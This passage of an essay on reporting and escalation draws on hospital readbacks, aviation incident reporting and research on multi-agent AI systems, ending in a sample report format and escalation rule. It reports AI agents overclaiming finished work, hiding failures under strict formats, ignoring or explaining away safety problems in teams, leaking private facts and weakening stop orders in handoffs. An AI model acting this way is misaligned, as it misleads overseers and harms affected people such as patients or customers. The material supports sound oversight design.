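Hospital laboratories can catch errors in telephone reports by asking the listener to repeat the message. In *Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information* (2004), Barenfanger and colleagues had laboratory staff do this and found 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5%). A readback takes seconds, and without it the callers would have hung up without knowing about these errors. The study doesn't show how many of the errors would have harmed a patient, or how many somebody would have noticed later.

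Repeating the words doesn't prove that both people understand them the same way. On 1 December 1974, a controller cleared TWA Flight 514 to approach Dulles airport, near Washington. The crew acknowledged the clearance and took it to mean they could safely descend to 1,800 feet. The controller expected the crew to keep the aircraft clear of the terrain themselves. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. A summary in the receiver's own words, as in I-PASS, is more likely to expose such a misunderstanding. If the crew had answered "We are descending to 1,800 feet now", the controller might have objected.

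A readback also can't correct a message that was wrong to begin with. If the lead wrongly tells the release manager that retries are safe, the release manager can repeat this accurately and still ship the bug that causes double charges.

### Confidential reports to an outside body

Investigators of the TWA crash learned that a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots. Nobody had hidden the incident, but the report had gone up United's hierarchy, and the warning didn't reach the people at TWA who needed it.

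In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, invited pilots and controllers to report safety incidents. But the FAA also punishes people who break its rules, so few trusted it with their mistakes. In 1976 it handed the collection of reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received well over a million reports.

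NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. People who report also get some protection from punishment. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, even if it learns of the violation another way. This protection doesn't cover crimes or aircraft accidents. When a report describes an urgent hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts whoever can fix it.

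Confidential reporting addresses fear and blocked channels, which the forms and scales can do little about. An engineer who is afraid to name the double charge in a report to the lead will still be afraid if the form has a box for it. The NASA engineer who never sent his email about *Columbia* might have used a channel that didn't require him to bypass the chain of command. Confidential reporting also lets the person who noticed the problem start the process, whereas an observer, such as one of Montgomery's liaison officers, has to be in the right place and ask the right question.

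Confidentiality makes the reports harder to use. Once NASA has removed the identifying details, a reader can't call the pilot to ask what happened next. The protection from punishment also affects what people report, because pilots have the most to gain from reporting a violation that the FAA may already have seen on radar. NASA therefore warns against using the number of reports to estimate how often something happens. A rise in reports may mean that there were more incidents or that people were more willing to report them.

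No trial has tested the system, and one would be hard to run. US airlines have become far safer since 1976, but their aircraft, training and collision warnings have also improved. The case for confidential reporting rests mainly on cases where someone reported a hazard in time for others to fix it. These are reasonable evidence that the system passes on information that would otherwise have stayed with the crew, but they don't show how many accidents it has prevented.

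## Reporting and escalation rules for agent systems

Unlike a general or a hospital manager, a developer who sets up a hierarchy of agents can keep a record of everything each subagent saw and did, and can change how all of them report by editing one prompt. Several designs use these abilities, but researchers have tested only some of them.

### Keep the record and pass references

A subagent can save code, charts or long reports to a file and give the orchestrator a short reference, which the orchestrator can pass on without rewriting the work. Anthropic recommends this for systems like its research tool, to reduce what it calls the "game of telephone". In the payments review, the retry subagent would save the log of all 40 simulated timeouts and report the line numbers of the three double charges. An engineer who doubts the finding can then check those lines in the log instead of relying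 on the orchestrator's account.

Anthropic's system, in which Claude Opus 4 directed Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent on an internal research test. That figure is for the whole system, not for the references alone. Salle and colleagues found no clear benefit from naming a history file in a summary. References help only if the reader opens them, and readers have little reason to do that when the summary sounds confident.

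Subagents can also write their findings to a store that all of them can read. The performance subagent could then read there that every retry opens a new database connection, even if the orchestrator missed the importance of this. Anthropic warns that agents sharing a store may duplicate work or keep responding to each other's notes, so the system needs a time limit or a rule that stops it when no new findings appear. Subagents that have read each other's conclusions are also less useful as independent checks.

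### Forward text unaltered

An orchestrator that rewrites a subagent's good answer risks making it worse. Fu-Hinthorn (2025) measured this problem in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures* for LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. GPT-4o handled 100 simulated retail customer-service tasks, with tools and instructions from up to six unrelated fields added as distractions. The study compared an arrangement in which subagents replied to the customer directly with one in which only the orchestrator could reply.

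The subagents that replied directly did slightly better throughout and used fewer tokens. Fu-Hinthorn attributes the difference to the orchestrator's paraphrasing. An earlier version of the orchestrator had done much worse, and three changes together raised its score by nearly 50%:

- a tool that forwards a subagent's answer word for word
- removing the orchestrator's routing messages from the subagents' context
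- trying different names for the tool that hands over a task.

Fu-Hinthorn doesn't give a separate figure for forwarding. Each task also needed only one subagent, so the orchestrator had nothing to merge. LangChain's *langgraph_supervisor* documentation recommends the forwarding tool to avoid information loss and save some tokens.

The payments orchestrator has to merge five reports, but it can forward the double-charge finding word for word and add a paragraph explaining why 412 passing tests don't contradict it. It should forward only findings that could change the decision, because forwarding all five reports in full would give the release manager 5,000 tokens to read. It should also name the source of each finding. This doesn't correct a false claim such as "Reviewed all 60 files", but it shows the release manager that the claim is the security subagent's own.

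### Write each summary from the record

When a job passes through several agents, each can write its note from the full record instead of from the previous note. This removed most of the information loss for the stronger models in Liu's experiment. On the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol lost the most, its notes contained 47% of the facts when it wrote them from the record and 24% when it wrote them from the previous note.

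If the writer of each note reads the full record, the number of tokens read grows quickly with the number of sessions. If each session of the retry review adds 150,000 tokens, the writer of the third note has to read 450,000. Over ten sessions, the writers read 8.25 million tokens in total, compared with about 1.5 million if each reads only its own session and the previous note. From the seventh session on, the record no longer fits in a million-token context window.

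*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) proposes a way to use records of that length. Software stores the text as a variable in a programming environment and shows the model only its length and opening. The model writes code to search the text, split it into pieces and call other models on them. The code stores the results in further variables, and the model sees only the beginning of anything the code prints. The model can therefore work through far more text than it could read at once.

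They compared this method with three others, using GPT-5.

| Task and length in tokens | Reading the text directly | Compaction | Coding agent with the text in a file | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on 1,000 documents (6–11 million) | 0% | 70.5% | 94.0% | 91.3% |
| Questions on a codebase (23,000–4.2 million) | 24.0% | 58.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |
| Classifying and counting entries (131,000) | 44.0% | 46.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% |
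| Finding matching pairs of entries (32,000) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.8% | 58.0% |

*Scores in the experiments by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab. The last row gives F1 scores.*

A coding agent that could search a file did slightly better than the recursive model on questions about documents and code. Calls to other models helped most when the answer depended on nearly every entry. They raised the recursive model's score by 20 points on the counting task and 14 on the matching task, but by only 3 to 4 on the other two. The comparison with compaction is somewhat unfair because the summaries came from a much smaller model, chosen to save money.

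On the 1,000-document task, the recursive model cost $0.99 per question on average, compared with $0.57 for compaction. A typical run was cheap, but a few cost far more. With a weaker model, adding levels of calls often lowered the score because programming errors spread.

This method still relies on reports. According to *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), each call works in its own context and returns only its answer. But the model that made the call still has access to the text, so it can check the answer or ask another question.

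### Give the report fields

A brief can specify separate report fields for the result, the evidence, what the subagent didn't do, what it is unsure about, and any departure from its instructions. The evidence field can separate what a log shows from what the subagent concluded. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* points out that ordinary summaries don't make this distinction.

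Experiments only modestly support using structured fields. KC and Budathoki found structured notes no better overall than free prose. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, six models were all better at finding the relevant lines of code from structured notes than from recent transcripts. But when a Kimi model continued tasks, structured notes raised its score by 6.05 points on those that depended on earlier conversation and lowered it by 9.43 points on those that depended on tools.

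A field also has to contain the right information. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied handoffs of private facts that came with rules about their use, such as "for the scheduler only". On a survival scale from 0 to 1, the rules scored about 0.80 in ordinary summaries and 0.57 in summaries of at most 25 words, while facts the next agent needed stayed near 1. Vague wording such as "use discretion" did little to stop receiving agents from revealing the private facts. They revealed them in 38–73% of cases, depending on the model, compared with under 15% when the rule was explicit.

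The researchers then added a field listing who was allowed to see each fact. Neither of the two main models leaked anything in 48 attempts when the lists were correct, but 44 of 48 attempts leaked when the lists were deliberately wrong. The researchers filled in the correct lists themselves, though, and a subagent might be less accurate.

Guo and colleagues found that strict formats can also encourage concealment, so the form needs a "could not test" option and a space for anything the other fields don't cover.

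### Ask questions and check a sample

If a report is unclear, the orchestrator can resume the subagent and question it, or open the record itself. Chu and Shen's lookup task showed how much a well-chosen question can save, but an orchestrator often doesn't know what to ask. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, describes a similar problem at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, when a weaker model consulted a stronger one. Cognition got better results when the weaker model shared its whole context and asked broad questions such as "what should I do?" The stronger model also had to learn to tell the weaker one which file to read instead of guessing the file's contents. An orchestrator could similarly ask a subagent, "What did you see that isn't in your report?"

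A checker needs a specific task. Anthropic warns that an agent told only to check whether work is good will approve almost anything. An instruction such as "For each claim, find the log line that supports it" gives the checker a task it can fail, because an unsupported claim has no such line.

Reading every record may cost too much, so an orchestrator can check a random sample. Suppose d of n reports are false and it checks k of them. The chance that the sample contains no false report is

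C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 2 false reports among 20 and a sample of 16, this is 153/4,845, or 3.2%. With a sample of 15 it is 5.3%.

| Reports | False reports | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including a false one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 20 | 2 | 16 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 29 |

*The sample needed when one report in ten is false (one in five in the first row).*

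Sampling therefore reduces checking only a little in a single payments review but a lot in a system with hundreds of subagents. The sample sizes in the table are correct only if the checker recognises every false report it reads. If it recognises 87%, the sample for a very large number of reports rises from 29 to 33. If only 1% of reports are false, the orchestrator has to check 299, even with a checker that misses none.

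Checking a sample of reports is a good way to find out whether a system's reports are reliable, but it can easily miss a particular false one. If 10 of 100 reports are false, checking 25 would catch only about 2 or 3 of them. If one false report could lead to customers paying twice, the orchestrator should check every report that a payment path is safe and sample the others.

### Set escalation triggers in advance

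Subagents might not interrupt anyone unless their instructions tell them to. Yan reports that, by default, Cognition's subagents didn't send their manager messages to pass on to other agents, because their training had never required it. A smaller Cognition model was also poor at recognising when it needed help. One remedy was to have it always consult the stronger model in fixed situations, such as a merge conflict, where two sets of code changes clash.

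The system also needs a channel for interruptions. In Anthropic's 2025 research system, the lead agent waited for a whole group of subagents to finish and couldn't redirect them while they ran. If a subagent had found a double charge in its first minute, the lead agent couldn't have acted on it until the slowest subagent finished.

An escalation trigger can be too strict or too loose. Suppose a company's subagents report 1,000 findings a week, 10 of which describe problems that could seriously harm customers, and the release manager has time to examine 60.

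| What subagents escalate | Serious findings escalated | Harmless findings escalated | Serious findings examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only defects they have reproduced | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Anything that could change what a customer pays | 9 | 50 | 9 |
| Anything unusual | 10 | 290 | 2 |

*An invented example. In the last row, the release manager examines 60 of the 300 findings at random.*

The loosest rule sends up every serious finding but gets the fewest of them examined.

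Escalation triggers should depend on both the possible harm and the subagent's confidence. Escalating a finding is worthwhile when the chance that it is real, multiplied by the harm that escalating would prevent, exceeds the effort of checking it. If a double charge would take 50 hours to fix and 10 minutes to check, any chance above 1 in 300 justifies escalating it. An inconsistent variable name that would waste five minutes isn't worth escalating even if the subagent is certain.

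The message also has to remain an order to stop. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes how a handoff can turn a stop into a caveat, for example by putting a deadline before it, citing a similar case that someone approved, or leaving the approval to a later agent. "Do not ship" might reach the release manager as "Ready to ship on Friday, subject to a check of timeouts." A separate field for holds, naming the only person who can lift them, would make it harder to weaken the order in this way.

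### Give someone responsibility for safety

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that agents must escalate safety concerns to their manager, along with many other ways to organise a team. In their main experiments, either one agent or a team built software that couldn't meet both of its goals. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, which had no direct contact with each other. Each arrangement had about 30 runs with each of five Claude models, and all agents in a run used the same model.

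One task was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% would have cost at least $1,445 per patient. In the other task, the software had to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views and include almost no misinformation, but the most popular articles were mostly misinformation.

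Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the sepsis detection rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the two weaker models. On the news task, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the others. To predict how a team will behave on a task, a company therefore can't rely on tests of a single agent or of the same team on another task.

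Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could also act. A second model read the agents' records and noted whether any agent had tested the finished software on real data, seen it miss patients, and tried to fix it. Teams tested less often and found fewer problems. When they did find one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Each coder had done its assigned part, but none was assigned to make sure the whole system was safe.

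Most of the obvious remedies didn't reliably close the gap:

- Reviewers approved each piece of work. This failed whether the reviewer was a separate agent, another coder or the manager, and even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.
- Every coder was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system.
- Any coder with a safety concern had to escalate it to the manager.
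- All the agents shared a group chat, which helped somewhat with the two strongest models on the sepsis task.

The escalation rule may have failed because it applied only after a coder had noticed a problem and did not require coders to look for one. In the ordinary teams, an agent saw harmful results in 27% of sepsis runs on average and in 7% of news runs.

Two other changes worked better, especially together. In one, the manager named one coder as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished system and free to edit any file. In the other, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work and gave it to every coder.

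| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety lead and specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

*Average gain in safety over an ordinary team, in percentage points, in the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues. Safety is the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles free of misinformation.*

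On the sepsis task, differences in testing, finding and fixing problems accounted for 76% of the safety lead's effect but only 6% of the specification's. The specification apparently made agents more cautious without making them check more. On the news task, these differences explained little of the gap, and a safety lead alone hardly helped. Arrangements were assigned at random, so the table is good evidence that they caused the gains. The evidence that testing explains those gains is weaker, because teams were not randomly assigned to run tests.

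The closest test of a way to bypass the middle layer also comes from Srinivasan and colleagues, who had teams write consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful clients. They put an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation and gave it authority over the whole team. When the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.1, teams with this lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent, and adding a safety document raised the score further.

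These experiments measured what the teams produced, so they don't show whether the agents' reports became more accurate. They used only Claude models. Because the goals conflicted, safer software also did worse on the business goal. For the payments review, the most useful lesson is probably to make one subagent responsible for running the whole service from order to payment, in addition to the five that review parts of it.

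### Train agents to report and merge

Developers can also train agents to write better reports, but it is hard to tell which report to reward because dozens of messages may have contributed to a review's single decision. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed 84 papers, systems and benchmarks up to May 2026 and found only one method that explicitly estimates the effect of a single message.

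That method, C3, replaces a message with alternatives and compares the outcomes. Suppose a developer plants the double charge in a test copy of the payments service. The orchestrator correctly recommends a delay in 9 of 10 runs when it receives the retry subagent's real report, but in only 4 of 10 when it receives "some timeout edge cases" instead. Training would then give the real report a reward of 0.5, the difference between the two success rates. Testing one alternative to each of five reports ten times would take 50 extra runs per review, and each additional message would add ten more.

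Merging subagents' results has received less attention than the work of individual agents. Both merging methods in Zhang's survey summarise the results, which Zhang calls "lossy and uncalibrated". Zhang found no method that accounts for how uncertain each subagent's claims are, and none that trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop.

A badly chosen reward can make communication worse. If a grader scores each message, orchestrators learn to send more messages. Rewarding reports that look complete may teach agents to overclaim. Rewarding correct decisions about defects that developers plant would be harder to game, but agents might then learn to report only those kinds of defect.

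### Pass internal states instead of text

Instead of writing reports, agents can exchange the numbers their models compute internally. *Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys these methods, many of which send the key-value cache, the stored results a model computes for each token it reads. The receiving model can then continue as if it had read the sender's context itself. This avoids the loss of information that occurs when an agent selects and rewords what to report.

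In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested whether receivers use what these caches contain. The sender saw four made-up facts, and the receiver had to answer a question about them. With the right cache, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model answered all 1,500 questions correctly. With a cache containing irrelevant facts, it got 23–25% right, about the same as guessing among four answers.

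On standard maths and science questions, which the receiver could try to solve alone, a cache from a different question did about as well as the right one. On one set of medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but using a cache from the wrong question lowered it by only 0.4. Much of a reported gain can therefore come from receiving any normal cache. The model also scored 100% when the made-up facts were in its prompt as text, so the experiment doesn't show that caches can carry more than a good report.

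The sender and receiver need compatible models unless a developer trains a converter. A more serious drawback is that people can't read a cache. When Cheng and colleagues sent the wrong facts, about 64% of the receiver's answers matched those facts, and there was no message a person could have checked for the mistake. In a payments review that worked this way, the release manager would have no subagent reports to question, though the agents' actions would still be logged.

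### Use fewer agents

The surest way to avoid losing information in handoffs is to avoid handoffs. Yan (2025) argued for this in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, using the example of two subagents building a simple game about a flying bird. One makes a background in the style of a different game, and the other makes a bird that doesn't match. Giving both agents the original instructions isn't enough, because each also makes small decisions that the other can't see. Yan concluded that agents should share full records and that developers should normally use a single agent. For very long jobs, Yan suggested using a separate model to compress the history, but warned that this is hard to get right.

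Ten months later, Yan described multi-agent arrangements that had worked at Cognition, in which only one agent makes changes and the others contribute analysis. For example, a review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of code changes that Devin proposes, and about 58% of them are severe. The reviewer works best when it starts without any of Devin's context, because it doesn't inherit Devin's assumptions and has less text to keep track of. Devin, which knows what the user asked for, decides which of the reviewer's findings to act on. Cognition reported these figures about its own product, without a comparison group.

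Yan still considers some communication problems unsolved, including how a subagent can report a discovery that should change what the other subagents are doing.

The payments subagents only review code, so they can't make conflicting changes to it, but five may still be too many. Anthropic advises dividing work by the context each agent needs, not by the type of work. For example, one subagent could review both retries and test coverage. If it found that a late approval can cause a double charge, it could check whether any existing test simulates a late approval, and the orchestrator wouldn't have to connect two reports. However, that subagent would have a longer context, and the system would have one fewer independent reviewer.

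### A sample report and escalation rule

The retry subagent could send the following report. In the last column, "tested" means tested in experiments on AI agents, and "borrowed" means the evidence or practice comes from people. Nobody has tested the whole combination.

| Field | Report | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Status | HOLD: customers can pay twice. Only the release manager can lift this hold. | Borrowed from hospital handovers, which start with severity |
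| Result | In 3 of 40 simulated timeouts, the bank approved the payment after the service had stopped waiting. The service charged again, and the customer paid twice. | Borrowed from armies' fixed report formats |
| Evidence | Simulation log, lines 212, 1,040 and 3,377. The log shows the charges. The explanation comes from my reading of the code. | Used by Anthropic, but not tested separately |
| Not done | I read 9 of the 11 retry files, but not the two that handle refunds. | Partly tested: agents hid fewer failures when the answer format was less strict |
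| Doubts | I don't know how often real banks approve late. The 10-second limit in the simulation comes from a 2021 code comment. | Partly tested: signals of uncertainty made receiving agents less overconfident |
| Deviations | The brief asked for tests on the bank's test server. It never approves late, so I wrote a simulation. | Untested |
| Instructions still in force | "Don't touch the live system until I say so." | Tested: agents followed instructions more often when software attached a list of them |
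| For other reviewers | Every retry opens a new database connection. | Untested |
| Anything else | Turning off automatic retries prevents the double charge, except for subscriptions. | Untested as a separate field |

The escalation rule tells every agent what to do before, during and after the review.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Before dividing the work, the orchestrator writes a safety specification that begins "No customer pays the wrong amount" and gives it to every subagent. | Tested on teams of Claude models; worked best together with step 2 |
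| 2. One subagent is the safety lead. It runs the whole service from order to payment and can open any record or place a hold. | Tested on the same teams, but with a lead that could also edit any file |
| 3. A subagent that sees a customer pay the wrong amount, even once, reports it immediately. | Borrowed from army commanders' lists of critical information |
| 4. Software sends the hold word for word to the orchestrator and the release manager at the same time. The orchestrator can comment on it but can't change or delay it. | Partly tested: word-for-word forwarding was one of LangChain's three changes, and an ethics lead outside the chain improved proposals |
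| 5. A subagent that can't finish reports "could not test". If a report is missing, the release waits. | Untested |
| 6. A checker compares every report that declares a payment path safe with its record, along with a random sample of the others. The subagent gets one chance to correct an error. If the report fails again, it goes to the release manager. | Model checkers tested; the single correction adapts a design in *Signed but Not Safe*, where the system abstains after a second failure |
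| 7. Before lifting a hold, the release manager restates the problem and the fix, and the subagent confirms or corrects this. | Borrowed from hospitals and aviation |

The numbers in step 6 and the trigger in step 3 will need adjusting. If most holds are false alarms, the release manager should narrow the trigger instead of letting the orchestrator filter the holds, because filtering would bring back the layer that step 4 is meant to bypass.
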